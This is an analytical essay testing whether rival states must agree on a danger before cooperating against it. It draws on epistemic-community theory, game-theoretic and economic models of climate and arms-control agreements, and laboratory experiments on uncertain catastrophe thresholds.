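# Whether rival states must agree on a threat before they cooperate against it

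## The claim that rivals must first agree on the danger

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, but secretly expanded its own program. Climate scientists agree that greenhouse gases from human activity are warming the planet, but emissions remain high.

Both facts raise doubts about the precondition thesis, a common argument that rival powers will act together against a danger only after their scientists and governments have come to assess it in the same way. People have made this argument about epidemics, pollution and nuclear weapons, and some now make it about American and Chinese talks on AI. The thesis implies that joint scientific work has to come first, and that diplomats who negotiate terms before the science is settled are probably wasting their time. If it is false, waiting for the science could waste years in which a deal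 was available.

### Haas on experts and uncertainty

Political scientists mainly explain the rules that states jointly set for themselves by the states' interests, the distribution of power among them, or what their leaders know and believe. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger 1996) reviews the field under those three headings. The claim that rivals must first agree on the danger belongs with the explanations based on knowledge, and the academic work closest to it is by the political scientist Peter Haas.

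In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, Haas (1992) asked how leaders decide what their country wants when they do not understand the problem they face. Many theories of international relations presume that a state's interests are clear. Haas thought this a poor description of problems such as damage to the ozone layer or avoiding nuclear war, where a minister often cannot tell what a policy will do. He argued that such uncertainty, usually sharpened by a crisis or a failed policy, makes leaders turn to specialists. The specialists explain what causes what, who would gain or lose from a given step, and how the problem connects with others. They change what leaders believe the national interest to be, either by telling them directly or by describing the problem so that leaders work it out for themselves. Policies converge when specialists with the same view influence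 several governments, or when one persuaded government persuades others. Experts who win posts in ministries and international secretariats can then keep the arrangement going even after the powerful states behind it can no longer compel the rest.

Haas calls such a group an epistemic community: a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members share four things:

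1. principled beliefs, meaning values that give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problem and how policies would change it;
3. notions of validity, meaning standards internal to the group for weighing and testing knowledge;
4. a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices aimed at the problem, presumably out of a conviction that human welfare will benefit.

Haas defines an epistemic community narrowly. To him, economists as a whole are a profession because they share methods but no single policy aim, though a group of Keynesians pressing a particular set of projects might qualify. Lobbies have a policy aim but keep it whatever the evidence, whereas members of an epistemic community, Haas argues, would withdraw from the debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs. Haas treats consensual knowledge as accepted belief, which may be wrong, so a mistaken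 consensus can also move governments.

In Haas's account, leaders want these experts to describe physical or social processes, not to guess at other governments' intentions. An atmospheric chemist can tell two hostile governments the same thing about chlorine and ozone, but cannot tell either whether the other will cheat. Where fear of cheating is the main obstacle to cooperation, even an epistemic community that works perfectly will not remove it.

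### How much Haas claims

Haas states the claim of necessity most plainly, writing that before states can agree on whether and how to deal with a problem together, "they must reach some consensus about the nature and scope of the problem", and also about how it relates to their other concerns. The word "some" allows both a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is close to a truism, since governments can hardly sign a treaty about a problem none of them has noticed. The strong reading, the only one worth testing, is the precondition thesis that cooperation requires a shared threat assessment, meaning agreement between governments on how serious a danger is and what causes it.

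Most of Haas's claims about experts are more modest. Haas calls epistemic communities "one possible provider" of advice. Their reach depends on the distribution of power between states and on domestic politics, and leaders often consult them to justify a policy already chosen. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into camps, politics tends to decide the outcome. Haas also cites John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped design the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War as a limiting case, because the economists could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. These passages support the claim that experts often influence cooperation, but not that cooperation is impossible without them.

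Nor does Haas think consensus is enough to make states cooperate. In talks on international commodity agreements, the new consensus was that cooperation would *not* bring joint gains, and efforts to coordinate policy collapsed. Haas also notes that states have reacted differently to the same agreed evidence, citing studies of how the United States, Britain and Canada regulated pesticides.

In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, the political scientist Mai'a Cross (2013) reviewed the research that had followed and found that most of it consisted of single case studies, usually of scientists. Such studies are weak evidence that expert communities are necessary, because a researcher who studies only episodes in which experts were active will not learn how often governments managed without them. Haas had asked researchers to compare countries where a community was active with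 countries where it was not, and to compare policy before, during and after its activity.

Cross sorts the objections to the theory into five groups. David Toke and Ronald Krebs argue that scholars overstate the experts' influence and take their access to decision makers for granted. Toke adds that governments may handle uncertainty better than experts do. Krebs suspects that the experts may be serving their careers or their own country's strategic interests. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop hold that experts get their way by joining political coalitions and bargaining, as everyone else does, which would mean that their knowledge is not what persuades people. Dunlop also finds it unclear which of the definition's four parts explains what the experts want.

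Krebs raises the most damaging objection to the precondition thesis. He grants that experts may dominate on technical questions, such as the consequences of pollution, but doubts that they shape leaders' views of basic international issues. Whether a rival is dangerous is among the most basic of these. Cross replies that many experts already work inside governments, so access is less of a problem than the critics suppose, and that the strength of an epistemic community depends on how cohesive and professional it is. Cross also extends the idea to diplomats, generals and clergy. The reply on access is persuasive, but the extension makes the theory hard to refute, because almost every treaty has a group of seasoned diplomats behind it and many of these groups would count as epistemic communities. Cross's main examples of cohesive generals and ambassadors also come from the European Union, whose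 members are partners, so they offer little guidance on how experts fare between adversaries.

Cross summarizes earlier research that found experts more influential when they could reach all the top decision makers, when they shaped the opening terms of a debate and left the decision to others, when good quantitative data existed, when the subject was a natural system, and when their aims fitted existing institutions. Arms talks between rivals meet few of these conditions. For instance, nobody can test theories of nuclear war by experiment, and Cross notes that policy makers who accepted the arms controllers' theory of deterrence were treating an untested idea as proven.

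### What would count against the thesis

The precondition thesis holds that agreement on the danger is necessary for cooperation, meaning that rivals never reach a deal without it. Evidence against the thesis would be a deal between rivals who lacked that agreement. Cases where rivals agree on the danger but reach no deal are evidence against a different claim, that agreement is sufficient, meaning that it always leads to a deal. Slow progress on climate change is therefore not evidence against the precondition thesis, though people often confuse the two claims and cite it as a refutation.

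Crossing consensus with cooperation gives four possibilities, each with a real example.

| | Cooperation | Little or no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | International rules against cholera, from the 1890s | Climate change |
| No consensus | American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Cholera talks before the 1890s |

The two cholera entries are the most favourable evidence for the thesis in the table. According to Cross, scientists disagreed over whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease, and when they settled on the microbe, governments were able to adopt international sanitary rules for the first time. The comparison is better than most because the disease was the same before and after, although trade, transport and diplomacy had also changed over those decades. The missile treaty is evidence against the thesis, because Washington and Moscow agreed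 to scrap both sides' missiles even though each saw the other's as the threat and its own as the answer to it.

A single sound counterexample refutes the claim that consensus is strictly necessary for cooperation, but it does not show that consensus makes no difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals face 100 dangers and reach consensus on 50 of them. They cooperate on 30 of those 50, and on 10 of the 50 where they disagree. Consensus is then neither necessary nor sufficient, since they cooperate on 10 dangers without it and fail to cooperate on 20 with it. Yet they cooperate three times as often when they have it (60 per cent against 20). Even that gap would not prove that consensus caused the cooperation. A frightening crisis might push scientists towards agreement and governments towards a treaty at the same time. Or cooperation might come first, and consensus follow once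 the parties have begun to share data.

### Agreement among whom, on what, and cooperation at which level

Where a case belongs in the table depends on how consensus is defined, and the entries above mix two definitions. For cholera and climate, consensus is scientific, meaning broad agreement among the relevant experts on a factual question. For 1987, it means agreement between two governments, which was missing. The difference matters because, as Cross observes, governments may perceive something as uncertain even when it is objectively certain. Scientific agreement may also exist on one side only. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the international idea of nuclear arms control to an American epistemic community, and describes even that community as several factions with some common ground against shared opponents. Almost no cases would count as consensus if the definition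 required unanimity among experts from both countries, but a great many would if a working majority in one country were enough.

Parties can agree that a danger exists and still disagree about its cause, its size, the threshold beyond which it becomes a catastrophe, or the remedy. Everyone at the cholera talks knew that cholera killed people, but they disputed its cause. The dispute mattered because quarantine makes sense against a microbe that travels with people and much less against bad air. The commodity talks failed because the parties agreed that the proposed remedy would not pay. The ozone treaty of 1987 looks like a case of consensus on whether certain industrial gases can destroy ozone, but less like one on what had caused the hole over Antarctica, which scientists settled only after the signing. A defender of the precondition thesis can rescue it from almost any counterexample by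 pointing to some more basic agreement that the parties did share, and a critic can manufacture counterexamples by requiring a fuller one. The only way to prevent this is to decide, before looking at a case, what the parties must have agreed on. In its strong form, the thesis requires agreement on the seriousness of the danger and its cause.

Cooperation, too, comes at more than one level. States may sign an agreement, they may comply with it, and their compliance may reduce the danger. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but violated it, so a critic of the precondition thesis who cites the convention as an example of cooperation without consensus has to say which level is meant. Less obviously, states can comply fully with a treaty without reducing the danger if it requires only what they were going to do anyway.

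### Two games and the free rider

Governments that fully agree about a danger may still fail to act. The standard explanation comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to build a dangerous weapon or hold back. The table shows the value of each outcome to A, with higher numbers better. B's values are the same with the roles reversed.

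| A's choice | B's choice | Value to A in a prisoners' dilemma | Value to A in a coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Hold back | Build | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Build | Build | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoners' dilemma, A does better by building, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. B reasons the same way, so both build and get 1 each, though each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Even if the two governments agree on every payoff, and so agree fully on the danger, they will still both build.

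When more than two states are involved, the same temptation produces free riding, in which a state benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. A government can accept every finding of climate science and still prefer that other countries cut their emissions.

The coordination game is the prisoners' dilemma with the 3 and the 4 swapped. Each state now prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. On average, holding back is then worth 4*p* to A and building is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. A therefore needs confidence that B will hold back, and verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, can provide some of that confidence. In a single round of the prisoners' dilemma, confidence doesn't help, because building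 is worth exactly 1 more than holding back at every value of *p*.

Experts can still make a difference by changing how governments see the payoffs. Suppose they convince both governments that a state which builds alone runs a serious risk of a disastrous accident, and the payoff for building alone in the prisoners' dilemma falls from 4 to 2. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival who holds back, and the dilemma becomes a coordination game. This is a simple example of Haas's mechanism, in which new knowledge changes what each state believes its interests are.

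The payoff numbers show only how each government ranks the outcomes. One government may hold back because it fears an accident, and the other because it cannot afford the weapon. They can cooperate without agreeing on the danger if each prefers mutual restraint to building alone and is confident enough that the other will hold back.

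## What formal models predict

The payoffs in the two games above were assumptions. Economists and political scientists have also built models that derive the payoffs from the danger itself, how its harm falls on different countries, or what inspectors can see. These models help show which kinds of ignorance and disagreement block a deal between self-interested states and which do not.

### A catastrophe beyond a threshold

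*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) models both gradual climate change and the risk of passing a tipping point. The model has *N* identical countries. Each unit of emissions a country cuts slows gradual warming, which gives every country a small benefit, *b*. If the total cut falls short of a threshold, every country also suffers a catastrophic loss, *X*. Each country can make a limited number of cheap cuts, at *cA* each, and then only expensive ones, at *cB* each.

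A cheap cut costs the country that makes it more than its own benefit, *b*, but less than the combined benefit to all *N* countries, so without the threshold the countries would be in an ordinary prisoners' dilemma. An expensive cut costs more than the combined benefit of slowing gradual warming, so the only reason to make one is to avoid the catastrophe.

Nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. All the countries believe that it is somewhere between *Qmin* and *Qmax*, with every point in the range equally likely. Suppose that each is doing its share of *Qmax*, so that the world is certainly safe, and that one country considers making one expensive cut fewer. It would save *cB* and forgo *b*, a net gain of *cB* − *b*. The total would now be one unit below the top of the range, which raises the probability of catastrophe from zero to 1/(*Qmax* − *Qmin*). The country would therefore expect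 to lose *X*/(*Qmax* − *Qmin*). It keeps to its share if this loss is at least as large as the gain, or

*X* ≥ (*cB* − *b*)(*Qmax* − *Qmin*).

When the condition holds, the countries are in a coordination game. They could all still do nothing, since no country can avert the catastrophe alone. If the condition fails, they are back in a prisoners' dilemma.

Barrett and Dannenberg assign values to the model for groups of ten players. An expensive unit costs 1 euro and returns 0.05 euros to each player, and the catastrophe costs each player 15 euros. A player who withholds a unit therefore saves 0.95 euros, and the dividing line is a range about 15.8 units wide (15/0.95).

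| Believed range of the threshold | Added risk from withholding one unit | Expected loss (euros) | Net saving (euros) | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 to 155 | 1 in 10 | 1.50 | 0.95 | Coordination game |
| 140 to 160 | 1 in 20 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Prisoners' dilemma |
| 100 to 200 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 0.95 | Prisoners' dilemma |

With a range of 140 to 160, cooperation breaks down in two steps. Each player first drops the expensive units and keeps contributing ten cheap ones, which lowers the group's total to 100. Catastrophe is certain that far below 140, so the cheap units no longer reduce the risk. Each costs 0.10 and returns only 0.05 to the player who pays for it, so the players drop those too. When students played this game for money, their behaviour changed sharply near the predicted point.

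The players in this model agree about everything, including how uncertain the threshold is. Even with the widest range, where the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200 units, they all know that each would end 14 euros better off if all ten paid for the full 200 units than if nobody paid for any. They still fail to cooperate, so agreement on the danger is not sufficient in this model, even with complete scientific consensus on that range. Narrowing the range restores cooperation.

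Impact uncertainty, or uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be, matters much less. If countries care only about average outcomes, a loss that might be 5 or 25 with equal probability has the same effect as a certain loss of 15. Barrett and Dannenberg's reasoning can be extended to governments that disagree about the loss. With a range of 145 to 155, the condition requires *X* to be at least 9.5, so a government that expects a loss of 10 and one that expects a loss of 100 would both keep to their shares. Each needs only to expect a loss of at least 9.5, which is less agreement than the strong form of the precondition thesis requires. Disagreement about the threshold would be harder to overcome, because governments that believe in different thresholds would aim at different totals.

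In this simplified model, countries are identical, decide once, and cannot punish one another. Barrett and Dannenberg think better early-warning science might narrow the range of uncertainty about the climate threshold, but the warnings may come too late or narrow it too little. Where the threshold remains too uncertain for countries to cooperate, they recommend penalties such as the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty, which change the payoffs without any new knowledge of the threshold.

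### Agreement before anyone knows who will lose

Real countries differ in how much they stand to lose, and research that reveals these differences can break up an agreement. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, traces the idea to work on constitutions by Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who argued that people who do not know how a rule will affect them will favour rules that are fair wherever they end up. The political scientist Oran Young applied this argument, known as the veil of uncertainty, to environmental treaties. Na and Shin turned it into a mathematical model of three countries in 1998, and Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, extended the model to any number of countries.

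In the three-country case, a unit of pollution cut anywhere is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third. Cutting *y* units costs a country *y*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. The countries first decide whether to join an agreement. Members then choose the cuts that maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. With these costs, the number of units an outsider cuts equals its own benefit per unit, and the number each member cuts equals the members' combined benefit per unit. An agreement is self-enforcing, or stable, if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. An indifferent country joins.

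Suppose first that the countries must decide whether to join before they learn which of them is which. Each expects a benefit of 2 per unit cut. If all three join, each cuts 6 units, the total is 18, and each expects a payoff of 2 × 18 − 6²/2 = 18. If one stays out, it cuts 2 units and the other two cut 4 each. The total falls to 10, and the outsider expects 2 × 10 − 2²/2 = 18. A country joins if the two payoffs are equal, so all three join, and their combined payoff is 54.

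Now suppose that they learn their parameters first. The table gives what each country would receive.

| Country's benefit per unit | No agreement | All three join | It leaves and the other two stay | All three join, with transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 36 | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| Sum | 29 | 54 | 51 | 54 |

The country that benefits least gets nothing from full cooperation and 10.5 from leaving, so it leaves. The other two do not stay together without it, because the country with parameter 2 would get 9.5 in the pair and 10 with no agreement. Both pairs that include the country with parameter 1 also fail, since that country would get 4.5 or 2 in them and 5.5 on its own. No coalition is stable, so better knowledge lowers the three countries' combined payoff from 54 to 29.

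With side payments, every country can do better by cooperating than by leaving. Full cooperation produces a total of 54, and the payoffs from leaving add up to 51, so each country can receive what it would get by leaving, with 3 left over to share. In the last column, the country that gains most gives up 12.5, and each country ends up 1 better off than if it left.

The three countries in this model know all along that a unit of cuts is worth 6 to them together, so they agree on how large the danger is. They don't know how it divides among them, and learning this makes cooperation harder. The model therefore casts doubt on the advice to finish the research before negotiating. But it isn't strong evidence against the precondition thesis, because it doesn't cover governments that disagree over the size of a danger.

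The result is also fragile. Before learning its parameter, each country is exactly indifferent between joining and staying out, so the full coalition depends on the rule for ties. The model also assumes that members cannot quit once they learn their parameters. A country that joined and then drew the value 1 would receive nothing by staying, but 10.5 by leaving. Na and Shin's argument therefore explains why states might sign early better than why they would keep complying.

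Finus and Pintassilgo found further limits when they varied the assumptions. With four or more countries, the veil yields a coalition of three where full knowledge yields a coalition of two, a small gain among 190 countries. If countries are uncertain about the size of the benefits, and that size is the same for everyone, the stable coalition has three members with or without learning, but learning raises the combined payoff because countries can fit their effort to the danger. Transfers can make diversity an advantage, since members with very different stakes have more to gain from trading with one another. With ten or more countries and a suitable system of payments, those that learn first do better than those that never learn. In *The role of uncertainty and learning*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) conclude that the conditions under which learning harms cooperation are "the exception rather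 than the rule".

Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph reached a more pessimistic conclusion, even for a danger that threatens every country equally. In their model, each country gains 1 by polluting, and its pollution harms every country by some fraction of 1. If the fraction is a tenth, ten countries must act together before restraint benefits them as a group. If it is a half, two are enough. The smallest group that benefits from restraint is also the stable one, because if any member left, the rest would go back to polluting. Learning that the danger is grave therefore shrinks the coalition, just when a large one would do the most good. For most parameter values, the countries did better on average if they never learned how grave the danger was.

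The two pairs of economists differ mainly in how they describe costs. Kolstad and Ulph assume that costs rise in a straight line, so countries either stop polluting altogether or do nothing. Finus and Pintassilgo assume that each cut costs more than the one before, which is closer to how most industries work and is a reason to prefer their answer. Even in the straight-line model, though, governments that are sufficiently averse to risk do best, for most parameter values, by learning before they join. Kolstad's own earlier draft also weakens the case for the veil. He found that uncertainty by itself makes agreements smaller, and that the prospect of learning can make them larger or smaller.

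Scientists who advise governments might be tempted to withhold knowledge that could break up a coalition. *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements* (Vosooghi and Caparrós, 2022) models this choice for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In the model, the panel knows more than governments do about the damage from emissions and controls what it releases. In equilibrium it discloses everything it knows above a certain threshold, even if this hurts the prospects for cooperation. *Information manipulation and climate agreements* considers the opposite temptation, to exaggerate. Exaggeration brings more countries into a treaty once they have heard it, but its overall effect, judged in advance, is ambiguous. Governments would presumably discount what an adviser with a reputation for exaggerating told them.

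### Deals between governments that believe different things

All the countries in these models hold the same beliefs. In the mid-1980s, economists debating whether the big industrial economies should coordinate their monetary policies plainly disagreed about how the world economy worked. One of them, William Branson, wrote that with so much disagreement, coordination was a topic for "the National Science Foundation, not a new Bretton Woods". He meant that the research should come before the treaty, in line with the precondition thesis.

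Frankel and Rockett (1986), in *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policy-Makers Disagree on the Model*, showed that this does not follow. Their simplest version has two central banks, one American and one European. Each sets its own money supply to bring its country's output and trade position as close as possible to target levels. The American bank is certain that one model of the world economy is correct, and the European bank is certain of another.

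If the banks act separately, each chooses the money supply that is best for its own country given what the other is doing. Because each bank is already at its best setting, a small change in its own policy does it almost no harm, but a small change in the other bank's policy can still help it noticeably. Each can therefore offer a change that it expects to do it little harm in return for one that it expects to help. This argument doesn't require comparing the two models, so it holds whether or not they agree. In general, the banks can find a package that each expects to gain from.

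Whether they actually gain depends on how the world economy works. To see how often they would, Frankel and Rockett took eight forecasting models that economists used at the time. All eight predicted that a looser monetary policy would raise output at home, but most of their other predictions differed. The predicted effect on American output of a 1 per cent increase in the American money supply ranged from 0.025 per cent to 0.75 per cent, and the models differed on whether the trade position would improve or worsen. Frankel and Rockett used each model in turn as what Americans believed, what Europeans believed and the truth, which gave 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, combinations.

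In one combination, the Americans believe the Federal Reserve's model and the Europeans believe the OECD's. They agree to expand their money supplies, by about 0.4 per cent in America and 1.6 per cent in Europe. If a third model, called LINK, is the true one, both sides gain as they had hoped. If any of three others is true, the deal leaves them worse off.

Coordination raised American welfare in 289 of the 512 combinations of American model, European model and true model, and lowered it in 206. These totals make coordination look more beneficial because they include cases where the American model was the true one. In those cases the United States could not lose, since it would not have accepted a bad deal. In the 336 combinations where all three models differed, the United States gained in 168 and lost in 156. The published version, *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policymakers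 Do Not Agree* (Frankel and Rockett 1988), used ten models and 1,000 combinations, and monetary coordination raised American welfare in 546 of them.

The two banks can therefore disagree, sign a deal and comply with it, and still fail to achieve the effect they wanted. Kolstad notes that this risk may slow agreement, because governments that know they could be wrong have a reason to wait for better evidence. Frankel and Rockett raised the possibility that negotiators should first compromise on a model of the economy and then use it to set policy, but they left it to others to calculate the results. If the compromise worked better, consensus would be worth seeking because it leads to a better deal, even though negotiators can reach a deal without it.

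In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called agreements of this general kind "incompletely theorised", meaning that the parties agree on what to do but disagree about why. He was writing mainly about judges and citizens. For instance, two people may agree to protect an endangered species, one because she wants stable ecosystems and the other because he believes that humans have duties to nature. The same law can satisfy both, and neither has to persuade the other.

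Frankel and Rockett's central banks disagree about cause and effect, and at most one of their models can be correct, so they run a risk that these two people do not. A treaty between rivals may resemble either case. Governments that give up a weapon for different reasons, such as fear and saving money, are like the two people, because the same treaty can satisfy both. If the governments instead agree on a joint safety measure but have different theories of how the danger arises, the measure may help only one of them, or neither.

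The 546 cases are not an estimate of how often real coordination succeeds, because the count gives every model equal weight, including some that few economists believed, and assumes that policymakers learn nothing from each other. A government that saw its rival embrace a proposal might well ask what the rival knew, and hostile governments would ask this more often than friendly central banks. Each bank could also see what the other was doing with its money supply, so neither had to worry about secret cheating, which is usually a concern for governments that want to limit weapons.

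### Inspections that expose the inspected

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully explain why rivals so rarely limit their weapons. A state can let its rival inspect whatever the rival likes, and with enough inspection neither side has to trust the other. Since limiting arms would save both sides money, Coe and Vaynman ask why states so seldom accept the inspections.

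In one formal model of arms control, inspectors who can tell whether a base holds forbidden weapons can also learn how to attack it. For a deal to work, inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal (the security requirement). Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

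This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the two requirements in a simplified version of the model. One state, the builder, could develop a new weapon, and another, the inspector, wants to prevent it. They are dividing something worth 100. If their deal collapses, the inspector can expect 70 and the builder 20, with 10 lost to arming or war. A secret attempt to develop the weapon reduces the builder's payoff by 1 each year and has a one in ten chance of success. Success would raise what the builder can expect from 20 to 80.

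A year of cheating is therefore worth 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5, to the builder. The inspector can reward compliance with at most the 10 that the deal saves. The builder loses this reward if the weapon succeeds and becomes public, or if the attempt fails and the inspector detects it. If the chance of detection is *t*, the expected penalty is (0.1 + 0.9*t*) × 10, which reaches 5 when *t* is about 0.44. No deal is possible if inspections would catch cheating less than about 44 per cent of the time.

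The builder can also expel the inspectors and arm openly. This is worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 − 1, or 25, to the builder. The deal must therefore give the builder at least 25, which leaves at most 75 for the inspector. Suppose inspections good enough to catch cheating 44 per cent of the time would also reveal so many weaknesses that the inspector could expect 80 from attacking. No division of the 100 can then satisfy both states, and the deal fails even though it would save them both money.

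Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This holds even if the two sides are hostile and do not agree that the weapon is a danger. The builder in the example would like to have the weapon but accepts restraint because the terms are good. In this model, rivals can cooperate without a shared threat assessment, and whether they do depends on how much an inspection reveals beyond the facts it is meant to check.

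How hard weapons are to monitor depends on the weapon and the country. Foreign spies can count warships without permission because warships are large, slow to build and easy to recognize, while cyber weapons have none of these traits. A state with a free press and civilian-owned factories has fewer secrets for inspectors to discover by accident than a state whose army runs the relevant plants. Biological weapons are among the hardest to monitor because they can come from small sites that look like ordinary laboratories, and the convention that bans them provides for no routine inspections.

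Coe and Vaynman test the argument on the great powers between the world wars. The naval treaties signed at Washington and London limited large warships without any inspections, because the British Admiralty and its rivals were confident that they would hear of a new battleship long before it was finished. Limits on armies and air forces were harder to check, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and its safety depended on keeping that secret. Inspectors would also have shown France that the British promise to defend it was worth little. The powers never agreed on limits for armies or air forces.

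Iraq had suspended its programs to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the programs without learning how he was protected. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had something to hide.

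Iraq also exposes two weak points in the model. Coe and Vaynman assume that inspections may miss real cheating but never produce a false alarm, but the war followed from a false alarm. They also assume that each side knows what the other stands to lose by opening up, but Washington largely did not know what Iraq stood to lose. A shared assessment of the risk that inspections posed to the Iraqi regime could therefore have helped, but atmospheric chemists or weapons scientists could not have supplied it.

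The historical evidence supports the claim that the trade-off is a common obstacle, but not that it explains most arms races. The rivalries that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the arming the trade-off caused. States can also reduce the problem, for example by having a third party carry out inspections and report only whether each side is complying, if both trust it to keep everything else secret. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman adds that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control more likely.

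### Paying to find out

Apart from the models of arms inspections, those described so far treat knowledge as something players either receive or don't, but someone usually has to pay for it. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, October 2026) adds a price for information to a game much like Barrett and Dannenberg's. Groups of eight players avoid a disaster if enough of them contribute. If too few do, each player loses everything with some probability, called the risk. The number of contributors needed is unknown, but a player can pay to learn it before deciding whether to contribute.

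Suppose that contributing in the game costs a tenth of what a player owns, and that the number of contributors needed is equally likely to be anything from zero to eight. One player's contribution then has a one-in-nine chance of deciding whether the group reaches that number. Contributing is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster when the group falls short, divided by nine, exceeds a tenth, so the risk must be above 90 per cent. If the player knew that the group was one contributor short, a risk above 10 per cent would be enough. The disaster is equally bad in both cases, so the difference comes from uncertainty about how many contributors are needed.

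Even so, no player will pay more for the information than it costs to contribute. A player who would otherwise contribute can use the information only to avoid wasted contributions, so it saves at most the cost of contributing. A player who would otherwise hold back does so because contributing loses more on average than it gains. The information can therefore add only gains smaller than those losses, and the losses cannot exceed the cost of contributing. In the simulations, where players copied strategies with high payoffs, information priced at a tenth of a contribution made groups more successful at almost every level of risk. When information cost as much as contributing, groups did worse than when it was not for sale.

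When a player who buys information can share it with the whole group, cooperation starts at lower levels of risk, because that player can coordinate everyone who is willing to act on the news. But players then free ride on information as well as on restraint. In a network where players pass messages along, fewer of them pay for information, although groups succeed more often overall. Haas's experts provide a service of this kind by carrying the same findings to several governments, and the model suggests that governments left to themselves will tend to pay too little for it.

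When fewer players buy information about the threshold, the group is also more exposed to lies. In the simulations, small errors in passing on the threshold did little harm, but false reports that no contributions were needed did a great deal. Those reports did up to three times as much harm when they came from the best-connected players as when they came from random ones. Buyers limited the spread of false reports by sending out true information that competed with them. Players who do not buy information act on the first message they receive and cannot tell who sent it. Rival governments usually can tell, and one that distrusts the other's scientists may refuse to act on a true warning until it has paid for its own research.

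## Laboratory experiments on catastrophe and uncertainty

The threshold model predicts that groups will avoid a catastrophe if they know the threshold that triggers it, even if they do not know how bad it would be. It predicts that they will fail if they do not know the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested both predictions on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany.

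### Known and unknown thresholds

The students played in groups of ten, with the payoffs from the model's worked example. Each student had ten poker chips worth 10 cents apiece in one account and ten worth 1 euro apiece in another. They could keep the chips as cash or contribute them to a joint project, which paid every group member 5 cents for each chip contributed. If the group missed the threshold, each member lost 15 euros on average. Each student also had 20 euros that could not be spent on chips, so that nobody would leave owing money. The instructions did not mention climate change.

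Every player first proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution of their own. The whole group saw these figures, but nobody had to stick to them. The players then chose their actual contributions simultaneously. They practised five times, with different partners each time, and then played once for real.

Ten groups played each of four versions. The threshold was either 150 chips or an unknown number between 100 and 200, and the loss was either 15 euros or an unknown amount between 10 and 20. A spinning wheel on the screen picked the unknown numbers after the players had contributed.

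| What was uncertain | Mean proposal for the group | Mean total pledged | Mean total contributed | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 150.9 | Avoided by 8 of 10 groups |
| The loss | 149 | 144 | 155.5 | Avoided by 10 of 10 groups |
| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77.2 | Certain for 9 groups, 93% likely for 1 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 79.9 | Certain for 7 groups, 80 to 91% likely for 3 |

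Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe. In each of the other two, a single student had given far less than they had pledged. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 made catastrophe certain. The other four faced at least an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and all four suffered it when the wheel was spun.

Impact uncertainty made no significant difference because even the smallest possible loss was larger than the gain from giving nothing. With the threshold at 150, a player who gave nothing instead of a fair share of 15 chips would save 6 euros and forgo 75 cents of benefit, a net gain of 5.25 euros. The smallest possible loss was 10 euros, nearly twice as much. The model implies that players who disagreed about the loss could also cooperate, but the experiment did not test this because all players were given the same odds.

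When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent of them contributed at least what they had pledged, although nothing forced them to. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent contributed less than they had pledged. Groups facing an uncertain threshold contributed about half of what they had pledged.

These students understood the game. Their estimates of the threshold averaged close to the true mean of 150, and most of them neither regretted their choices nor felt betrayed. They shared an accurate view of the odds and still failed, so consensus was not enough here. The model predicted that they would contribute nothing, which was too low. About a third gave exactly ten chips, the number of cheap ones.

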